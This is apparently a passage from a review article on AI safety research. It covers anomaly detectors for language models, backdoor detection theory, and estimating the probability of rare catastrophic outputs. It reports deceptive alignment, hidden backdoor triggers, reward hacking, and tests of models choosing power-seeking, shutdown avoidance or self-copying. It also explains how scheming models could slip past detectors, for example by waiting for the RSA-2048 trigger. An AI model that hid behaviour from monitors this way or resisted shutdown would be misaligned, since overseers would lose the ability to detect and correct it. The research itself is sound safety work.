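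ARC's main hope was to use more than one sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. When an AI defends the diamond in a new way, the two readings agree because the diamond is still there. A robber who wants them to agree has to tamper with each sensor separately. Overseers could therefore require an explanation to account for each reading individually on the new input, and then test whether it also accounts for their agreement. A new defence would pass this test because the explanation has to include the diamond being safe, which is also why the readings agree. If there was tampering, the test would fail, because overseers could include its effect on each reading without including the fact that it makes them match. ARC postponed further work on this idea until it knew how its explanations would work.

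David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who had criticised its search for explanations, doubted that a suitable boundary existed between new situations and tampering. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond falls back into place. It is unclear whether the diamond then stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Others at ARC agreed that events like this would cause false alarms but expected them to be rare, whereas Matolcsi thought an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough to cause one. Nobody could settle the question without a working algorithm.

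ARC's later answer relied on tampering being fragile. If the AI carried out only half of a plan to defend the diamond, the robber might succeed, and every camera would show an empty vault. If it carried out only half of a plan to tamper with the cameras, one might show a diamond while another showed an empty vault. Overseers could therefore use the predictor to check what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and flag the plan if they contradicted each other.

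Matolcsi thought this was clever but found cases where it would go wrong. An AI might hire people to tamper with the cameras, and removing part of its plan would probably lead them to tamper with all of the cameras or none. ARC hoped to deal with this by removing parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, but Matolcsi never understood how that would work. Part of the explanation for a successful defence is that gravity is constant, and it's unclear what the cameras should show without that fact. The test could also flag an honest AI. If a robber tried to tamper with two cameras and the AI was protecting both, removing half of its actions would leave one exposed. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

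He also questioned whether betrayal would look unusual. A scheming model might have the same reason for behaving well in training and attacking later, because each was the best available way to gain power. If overseers define the usual reason narrowly, they will get false alarms in new situations, but a broad definition may include the betrayal. The explanation in ARC's paperclip example is detailed enough to distinguish a fixed decision to be honest from a change of strategy. The disagreement is mainly about whether an actual explanation would make that distinction, and nobody has one to examine.

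ARC often worked on a simpler problem in which it was clear what counted as an anomaly. Developers have a slow model they trust, and they train a faster one to give the same answers. The detector has to identify when the two models would disagree, without running the slow one. Matolcsi was also pessimistic about this simpler problem. A strong chess program may often choose the same move as an exhaustive search of all possible continuations, but he couldn't imagine matching its neural activations to the steps of that search.

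### Tests on language models

Experimenters could start work without a definition of an explanation. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), Erik Jenner and several collaborators reduced the task to a network, a set of trusted inputs and a set of untrusted ones. The detector sometimes has access to the untrusted inputs during training, but without labels showing which are anomalous. Jenner and colleagues noted that ARC was working mainly on theory, or on experiments in highly simplified settings. Other organisations built the tests that used language models.

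In 2023, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, published a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, which means making the evidence look good when the underlying facts are bad, as the robber does with the cameras. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), Redwood's researchers generated stories, questions about them, and fallible measurements of the true answers. They set aside trusted examples in which the measurements were correct, and scored methods on how well they detected false measurements elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues thought most of the methods Redwood tried were simple and better ones probably existed, but Redwood had no concrete plans to continue.

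In December 2023, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI published "quirky" language models, which it had trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. The rule sometimes gave the right answer, but the model reached it in a different way than it did for Alice. The researchers then trained a detector on easy questions with Alice's name and tested whether it could pick out the Bob cases among hard questions.

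Researchers score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomalous example as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EleutherAI later recalled that a simple method averaged 0.95, and nearly 0.99 on the tasks where the models had learned Bob's behaviour well.

However, a detector could get a perfect score just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". In 2024 EleutherAI replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and tested detectors only on names that had not appeared in the trusted data. This made several of the tasks harder.

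EleutherAI also tried methods that came closer to the "mechanistic" part of the idea. A simple baseline records the model's activations $a$ and measures how far they are from the trusted average $\mu$:

$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where they vary little. The newer methods used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the value of one of its components were replaced with that component's average. These methods were meant to detect when the model's answers on two examples depend on different components even though the activations are similar.

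On Mistral 7B, a small open-weight language model, the baseline averaged 0.871, the highest score among detectors that judged one example at a time. The best method based on attribution patching alone scored 0.852, and combining the two didn't help. The ranking was not stable. Johnston and colleagues, who also worked at EleutherAI or with its researchers, give 0.816 for the same baseline in 2025, slightly below the attribution methods. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model:

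| Detector | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, distance from the average | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, compared with nearest neighbours | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Component effects, distance from the average | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Component effects, compared with nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Component effects on a probe, compared with nearest neighbours | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, with access to a batch of unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

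The last row's detector had an easier task because it could look for directions in which the test data varied more than the trusted data. Overseers could use it to recognise bad behaviour after collecting examples of it. They would need one of the other detectors to stop a catastrophic action the first time a model attempts it. Given one normal and one anomalous example, even the best of these others ranked the normal one as more suspicious about one time in seven on Mistral and one in four on Llama.

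The scores behind these averages differed widely between tasks. For each model, at least one detector scored nearly perfectly on arithmetic. When the question was whether a city's population exceeded a given number, the best score was 0.987 on Mistral but 0.581 on Llama. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

Problems with the test setup explain some of the failures. On three tasks Llama hadn't properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, which left little for a detector to find. On a set of science questions, over 99% of the easy examples had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so nearly everything in the test was unfamiliar. But Llama had clearly learned the difference on the population task, and the detectors still missed it. EleutherAI called its results on Llama discouraging and gave work on MAD a lower priority.

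The best predictor of success was how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to the overall variation. No detector did well when this ratio (using squared distance) was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Detectors based on activations also tended to succeed and fail together, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between their scores. They seem to have been detecting much the same thing, which helps explain why trying more of them helped so little. A breaker in ARC's game on paper would propose a model in which the two kinds of activation lie close together.

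One result does match the original definition well. When Bob's rule happened to give the correct answer, the output was normal and only its cause was unusual. The detector with access to test data still scored 0.926 on these examples with Mistral, compared with 0.964 when Bob's and Alice's answers differed, so it didn't depend on the model making a mistake.

None of these detectors contained an explanation of the model's behavior. They looked for statistical outliers among activations or estimated effects, so their failures are evidence about outlier detection and don't refute ARC's proposal. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and more realistic tests.

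In 2022, ARC had suggested more natural tests, which wouldn't require researchers to train odd behaviour into the model. For example, when a character in a story gets a fact wrong, the language model writing the story may be unable to produce the right answer, or it may predict that the character wouldn't know it. A detector given only errors with one of these causes should flag errors with the other. Researchers would still need some other way to find out which cause was behind each error.

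### Backdoors and the limits of detection

ARC also suggested testing detectors on backdoors. A backdoor is a modification that makes a model behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. It resembles deceptive alignment because the trigger acts as the model's cue to stop behaving well. Detecting a backdoor by examining only the model can be infeasible, since Goldwasser and colleagues had shown in 2022 how to hide one using the mathematics of digital signatures. An overseer who watches the model in use has an easier task, because they only need to decide whether the current input contains the trigger.

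Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, expressed this easier task as a game.

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$. The functions answer 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
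4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can see exactly how the function works and can also sample its outputs. If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender would have no basis for telling which one was. Choosing the trigger at random prevents this.

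Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing time, the greatest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For neural networks it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. Defence is therefore reliable when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

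The defender wins by learning what the original function would probably have done. They take a sample of the function's answers, use it to predict the answer on the given input, repeat with fresh samples, and take a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer, they report a backdoor. Each sample has to be large enough to give a good prediction but small enough that it will probably miss the inputs where $f$ and $f^*$ differ. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, samples of about 200,000 answers and enough votes would let the defender win at least 98.5% of the time.

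The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that this defence probably won't carry over to deceptive alignment, even though $\varepsilon$ should be small enough for detection. Training would probably correct a deceptive model that differed from an honest one on more than a tiny fraction of training inputs. But the defence works because a fresh sample is unlikely to include a randomly chosen trigger. A deceptive model would recognise its opportunity by reasoning about its situation, and a new model trained on its answers might learn to be deceptive in the same way.

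The defence also takes exponential time. A defender limited to polynomial time can still win for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. Their attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker then alters the key so that it works everywhere except at the trigger, inserts the opposite output for the trigger, and scrambles the circuit to hide the change. An efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing.

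Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything so precise, but ARC took the result seriously because trained networks are already largely unreadable. A defender with the original key, however, could easily compute the correct answer at the trigger, and an AI's developers have comparable information because they can observe its whole training. ARC hopes this information could make detection feasible even in the worst case, but has not proved it.

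One of the paper's defences examines how a function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If an input triggers the backdoor, and the original tree reaches a leaf after $a$ questions and the backdoored tree after $b$, then the two trees disagree on every input with the same answers to those questions. When all inputs are equally likely, these make up at least a fraction $2^{-(a+b)}$ of them, so for the backdoor to be rare, $a$ or $b$ has to be large. A small tree rarely needs many questions for a random input. For example, a tree with 1,000 leaves needs 20 or more questions for at most about 0.1% of inputs. A long path is therefore a strong sign of a backdoor, and the defender can find it by running the tree once on that input.

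Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence and think such defences have a better chance of transferring to deceptive alignment, because they don't rely on training a new model. They had few examples, though, and the obvious extension to Boolean formulas, which checks each gate separately for improbable combinations of inputs, fails. Thomas Read found a formula whose backdoor is triggered only when the last input is 0 and all the others are 1, even though every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the backdoor, so a defence might still be possible.

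The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made MAD an optional part of its plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher giving a personal view writes that MAD would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its developers didn't intend. But nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher doubts that anyone at ARC can explain in detail how MAD would work. Many colleagues remain optimistic, but they have mostly set MAD aside while they try to explain why models perform well.

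## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

ARC also wanted to use heuristic explanations to estimate how often a model does something too rare to appear in random samples, a problem it calls low probability estimation (LPE). Unlike with ELK, researchers can check their answers, because with enough computing power they can measure an output's probability by brute force. LPE was the subject of ARC's first empirical paper, and researchers at Anthropic and several universities have since worked on related problems with more realistic models.

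### The catastrophe detector

Let $M$ be a model, $D$ a distribution of inputs that somebody can specify exactly, and $C$ a test that returns 1 for outputs with a certain property and 0 for all others. LPE is the task of efficiently estimating

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))=1]$$

If the probability of a rare output is well above $1/n$, running the model on $n$ random inputs gives a reasonable estimate. If it is far below $1/n$, the sample will almost always contain no such outputs, so the researcher can't tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

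The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The catastrophe detector $C$ examines a suggested action and returns 1 if it would be catastrophic. The detector needs a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe the assistant might suggest, and it must be possible to build a useful assistant that almost never triggers it. The detector may be too slow to check every output after deployment, so overseers would want to estimate in advance how likely the assistant is to trigger it.

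Nobody knows how to build such a detector. ARC's default idea is to use a weaker, trusted AI with advantages over the assistant. It could take more time, question the assistant about each part of a plan, run its own experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand. Even a small chance of recognising a well-disguised catastrophe would be useful, because a deceptive assistant would then trigger the detector more often than an honest one. The detector would fail if there were catastrophic actions it could not detect and the assistant knew which ones they were. It would also fail if it mistook harmless actions for catastrophic ones more often than a deceptive assistant slipped up. ARC hoped that mechanistic anomaly detection would make detectors more reliable. But it gave work on detectors low priority, because it thought the more likely problem was that nobody would find a good way to estimate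 the probability.

### Three reasons to estimate what never happens in tests

ARC points out that developers may run a model on far more inputs in deployment than in training, so they can't rely on training to make a behaviour rare enough if a single occurrence would be unacceptable.

The inputs may also change. An event that almost never occurs on the training distribution may become common when users try to jailbreak the model, or when a goal the model learned in training leads it to behave differently in new circumstances.

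Deceptive alignment is an especially difficult case of such a change. ARC proposes choosing a distribution $D$ so broad that it gives every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and then estimating the probability of catastrophe on $D$. Even a careful deceptive model would presumably mistake a test for a real opportunity now and then. If it did so once in a trillion inputs, no tester would ever see it. But catastrophic actions are complicated, and an honest model would take one by accident far less often than that. An estimate could therefore be quite inaccurate and still distinguish the two models.

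To get such an estimate without finding a catastrophic input, overseers would look for structure in the network. Suppose the detector flags an action only when the action scores too high in 20 respects at once, and overseers find the feature in the model that causes each high score. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, and overseers have no reason to think the features are related, the estimate is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$.

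An estimate could also be something to train against. In adversarial training, a red team searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves, and developers train the model until it no longer misbehaves on them. Suppose a red team finds inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and estimates the probability of misbehaviour as a weighted average over them:

$$\hat P = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, C(M(x_i))$$

Changing the model lowers $\hat P$ only if it changes what the model does on those inputs, so minimising this estimate is essentially adversarial training. (Gradient descent would need a smooth score in place of $C$.) An estimate from the model's internal structure doesn't depend on a list of bad inputs, so minimising it might also remove failures that no red team has found. This possibility is the main reason ARC cares how a method arrives at its estimate as well as how accurate the estimate is.

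### Four methods

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested four methods on a much simpler version of the problem. Wu had earlier written ARC's estimator for the Max-of-K network. In the experiments, a small language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. It always outputs the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs a particular token $t$ on random inputs.

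Two of the methods use importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for studying rare events. They draw inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which $t$ is more common than under the original distribution $p$, and correct for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right]$$

If an input is a thousand times more likely under $q$ than under $p$, it counts as one thousandth of a case. The estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that covers the relevant inputs, but a reliable estimate from a limited number of samples requires a good $q$.

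Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds $q$ one position at a time.

1. Draw a batch of inputs, starting with the original distribution.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the logit of $t$.
3. Multiply the probability of each token by $\exp(s/T)$, where $s$ is that estimate and the temperature $T$ controls the strength of the change.
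4. Draw a new batch from the adjusted distribution and repeat. The final answer is the average of the corrected estimates from all the batches.

ITGIS treats the positions separately, so it can't represent a rule such as "output $t$ when the last two tokens are the same". Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can, because it takes a random walk through complete inputs.

1. Pick a position at random and use the gradient there to propose a replacement token.
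2. Accept or reject the replacement by a rule that makes the walk visit each input in proportion to $p(x)\exp(M_t(x)/T)$, where $M_t(x)$ is the logit of $t$.
3. Discard the early part of the walk, and apply the importance-sampling correction to the rest.

Both methods have to find inputs that produce $t$. Wu and Hilton's other two methods, which they call activation extrapolation, avoid this by running the model on ordinary inputs, fitting a distribution to its activations, and extrapolating to the rare event.

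Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is the one closest to ARC's theory.

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record the activations just before the output layer.
2. Rescale these activations so that they vary equally in every direction and the directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest vector in this space that would make the model output $t$.
4. Split each activation into a part $a$ that lies along this vector and a remainder $b$.
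5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and count the fraction of the $n^2$ combinations that would make the model output $t$.

The last step applies the presumption of independence to $a$ and $b$. A small example shows what it gains. Suppose each part is a single number, the model outputs $t$ when $a+b$ is at least 8, and three runs give the pairs (4, 3), (1, 4) and (1, 2). The real sums are 7, 5 and 3, so random sampling would estimate the probability as zero. QLD also considers the combinations that did not occur:

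| | $b=3$ | $b=4$ | $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=4$ | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| $a=1$ | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| $a=1$ | 4 | 5 | 3 |

One of the nine sums reaches 8, so the estimate is 1/9. This estimate is wrong if something in the model prevents a high $a$ from occurring with a high $b$. That can happen even though step 2 ensures that the two parts are uncorrelated, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

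The gain is largest when both parts contribute equally to the rare event. Wu and Hilton worked out the case where $a$ and $b$ follow bell curves. If the event depends on $a$ alone, QLD needs about $1/p$ samples to detect an event of probability $p$, just as random sampling does. If both parts contribute equally, it needs about $1/\sqrt p$. For an event with a one-in-a-billion probability, QLD then needs about 32,000 samples instead of a billion. If one part matters twice as much as the other, it needs about 100,000. In a real model, $b$ has hundreds of dimensions and $a$ has only one, so Wu and Hilton had to choose an unusually important direction for $a$.

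The last method, Gaussian Logit Difference, is a simple baseline. It measures how far the logit of $t$ falls below the highest logit, fits a bell curve to these shortfalls, and calculates how much of the curve lies beyond zero. If the average shortfall is 10, with a standard deviation of 2, the shortfall would have to be five standard deviations below average for $t$ to have the highest logit, which happens about three times in ten million. In the experiments, Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula, with constants fitted to the results.

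### Importance sampling wins

Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters, Python code, English words and Spanish words. They drew each token independently, so the inputs had the right vocabulary but made no sense. For each model and kind of input, they ran the model on $2^{32}$ samples, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. (For hexadecimal characters, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens.)

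Each method could run the model about $2^{16}$ (65,536) times. Random sampling would need more runs to reliably find even the most common of these tokens, but QLD could in principle have detected all of them, because the square of 65,536 is more than four billion.

If the true probability is $p$ and a method estimates $q$, its loss is

$$\frac pq - \ln\frac pq - 1$$

This depends only on the ratio between the two numbers. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. A method that estimates zero would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula that they fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. These are the average losses:

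| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row represents random sampling, which would have given no information about any of the tokens. All four methods did better, but both forms of importance sampling beat QLD at every model size. QLD had the lowest loss on only one of the 24 combinations of model and input (Spanish words in the one-layer model). Its advantage over guessing also shrank in the larger models, while MHIS kept its advantage. Even the best result in the table is only about as good as overestimating every probability by a factor of ten.

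When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still performing worse than importance sampling. An uneven split between $a$ and $b$ should matter less as the number of samples grows, so they concluded that the problem was the assumption that $a$ and $b$ are independent.

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, had contributed theoretical ideas to the project. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he praises the paper but reminds readers that it presents a negative result for ARC's methods. ARC doesn't dispute the ranking. It justifies continuing by arguing that importance sampling must fail whenever the rare inputs are too hard to find, and it repeats this argument in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits used in cryptography. Nobody can feasibly find an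 input that produces a chosen string, so importance sampling would estimate that string's probability as zero. But someone who sees that the model computes a hash can treat the bits as random and estimate $2^{-256}$.

This shows that importance sampling isn't enough in the worst case, but not that ARC's methods would succeed there, because the person in the example recognises the hash function and QLD has no comparable way of recognising what a network computes. ARC had also found a serious flaw in the more general approach of following a distribution through a network one layer at a time. Suppose the first layer computes a scrambled bit from the input and passes on both the bit and the input, and the second layer computes the same bit again and checks that the two match. The bits always match, but a method that follows one layer at a time doesn't keep track of how the first bit was computed,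 so it treats the two bits as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

A later study makes the original ranking look less secure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using true probabilities, which an overseer wouldn't have. They repeated the tests with a loss that stays finite when a method estimates zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. QLD never did, but it systematically overestimated probabilities, especially for those tokens.

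Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with typical activations, keeps those that bring $t$ closest to being the model's output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass at each of seven thresholds, the estimate is $10^{-7}$. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat the new method because it tended to overestimate. An overseer worried about catastrophes might prefer QLD for that reason. However, a method that overestimates every risk would also overestimate the risk from an honest model, which makes it less useful for telling honest and deceptive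 models apart.

### Matolcsi's objections to the larger plan

Matolcsi's other objections would apply even if QLD had performed best. The first concerns the choice of input distribution. Suppose an explanation shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three should occur together in about eight of every trillion prompts. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than other prompts are. That correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so analyzing the model alone will not reveal it.

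ARC accepts this and aims for estimates that reflect the information the model has about its inputs. Matolcsi finds this standard reasonable but doubts it would help with ordinary misbehaviour, since a model probably has no information about how often users will provoke it into acting strangely.

Overseers could instead train the model to lower the estimate, as in the generalised form of adversarial training. Matolcsi thinks this is promising and would like to see experiments with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. He is less hopeful about the ambitious version, in which the red team has to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without being able to give a single example. The estimate would also have to be very reliable, or training would teach the model to exploit errors in the estimate.

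He also repeats one of Christiano's examples, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. One day somebody will publish the factors, and the model will be able to check them by multiplication. Until then, any distribution that people can write down will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability. Even a perfect estimate of the probability of the model behaving badly would therefore be so close to zero that training against it would have no effect. The Alignment Research Center discusses the same kind of case and hopes to handle it by understanding the future inputs as well as the AI does, but has no method for doing so.

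Matolcsi worries most that accurate estimates may be impossible. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random dictionary words and estimating the probability that it will write a story of at least 100 words that ends with a particular threat. The model could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds.

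ARC agrees that probably no efficient method can give accurate estimates for every network, because the general problem is at least NP-hard. It hopes that an estimate can be as well informed as the process that produced the network. Overseers would start by treating the weights as random, then gradually take account of all the information that training used to select them. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what it would mean for an estimate to be this well informed, and says he still can't explain it. He thinks there is a clearer interpretation, in which a scheming model has some belief about how likely its signal is to appear and overseers want to extract that belief. But extracting it is the ELK problem again, and following distributions through a network doesn't obviously help with that.

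### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Researchers at Anthropic started from the same practical problem as ARC, that a company may test a model on thousands of queries and then deploy it on billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how the risk grew as they tested more queries and extrapolated the trend, without trying to explain the model.

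A chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can lead to different answers. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows a given behaviour. A query that fails to produce dangerous instructions in one test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. In a deployment with $n$ queries, the riskiest one should have an elicitation probability of about $Q(n)$.

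To forecast $Q(n)$, they used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions, whatever the typical values look like. Jones and colleagues expected one of these, the Gumbel distribution, to fit the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the elicitation probability. In the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the chance of exceeding a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Since one query in $n$ exceeds the score that corresponds to $Q(n)$, which they write as $Q_\psi(n)$, this gives

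$$\ln\frac1n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

They fitted the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extended the line to larger values of $n$. The line implies that $-\ln Q(n)$ follows a power law in $n$. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. It should shrink by the same factor with every tenfold increase in $n$, which gives a probability of about 0.2% for one query in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000.

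The argument for a Gumbel distribution is loose. Jones and colleagues treat the search for the riskiest query as a kind of optimisation, like language-model training. They then reason by analogy with the scaling laws of training, where the logarithm of the loss falls steadily as training grows. The forecasts therefore depend on evidence that the pattern holds.

For the main tests, they had an AI write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured how likely several Claude models were to answer with a specific harmful sentence. They could calculate this probability directly, without waiting for the model to produce the sentence. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000 queries, an increase of almost three orders of magnitude. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries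 in the test.

| Forecast for harmful sentences | Power law | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the chance of at least one harmful answer, in orders of magnitude | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their forecasts, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. Forecasts were more accurate with larger tests, and those based on the power law were much less likely to be falsely reassuring than those based on the bell curve.

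They also tested whether Claude would choose actions that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The questions were multiple-choice, and the instructions about the model's role varied between queries. On average, the forecast for the worst instructions was off by 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. When a red team had to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer, following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, rising to 79% when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

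All these forecasts assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that companies use past queries for testing. Their suggestion addresses the first of ARC's three reasons but not the other two. A deceptively aligned model would behave well on every query that resembled a test, so even the riskiest test queries would not reveal what it would do later.

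### Tail risks in realistic answers

A single fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words. Jones and colleagues used one mainly because measuring the real elicitation probability takes so many samples, and they suggested importance sampling as a way to reduce that number. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) put this suggestion into practice.

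The first experiment measured how misleading a single answer can be. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Their method changes the distribution of answers, where Wu and Hilton had changed the distribution of inputs.

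1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its activations that makes it more willing to comply.
2. Keep this version close to the original by mixing the two models' predictions for each word, or by switching back to the original after the first few words.
3. Choose the strength of the vector, the mixture and the switching point that work best on a tenth of the requests.
4. Sample answers from the unsafe version, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model would have been to write it, relative to the unsafe version.

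Angell and colleagues' estimates matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They could not confirm estimates of much smaller probabilities, because their brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples, which would contain only about one harmful answer even at a probability of one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also found that a model's behaviour depends heavily on wording. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, but the riskiest of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. They accurately predicted the worst-case risk for 70% of their reworded requests using estimates for the other 30%. This was an easy test, though, because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request in the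 70% was very similar to some they had measured.

Other teams soon reported better results on similar tasks. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They pause it at intervals and copy the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful, giving each copy a smaller weight so that the estimate remains correct on average. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, their estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues with the same number of samples. The harmful answers were not very rare, with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%.

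The best version of the method was only about twice as efficient as random sampling on a much rarer event, a toxic ending to a children's story, which had a probability of about one in 80,000. The method did worse than random sampling when it chose which answers to copy by how harmful they were so far. It worked better when it initially grouped answers by the model's internal activations, which seem to indicate where an answer is heading before the text does. Liu and colleagues can also reuse their samples if the definition of harm later becomes broader. When they lowered the toxicity threshold, their best estimates stayed within about 2% of the truth, while the method of Angell and colleagues was off by 58% because it had concentrated its samples on the original definition.

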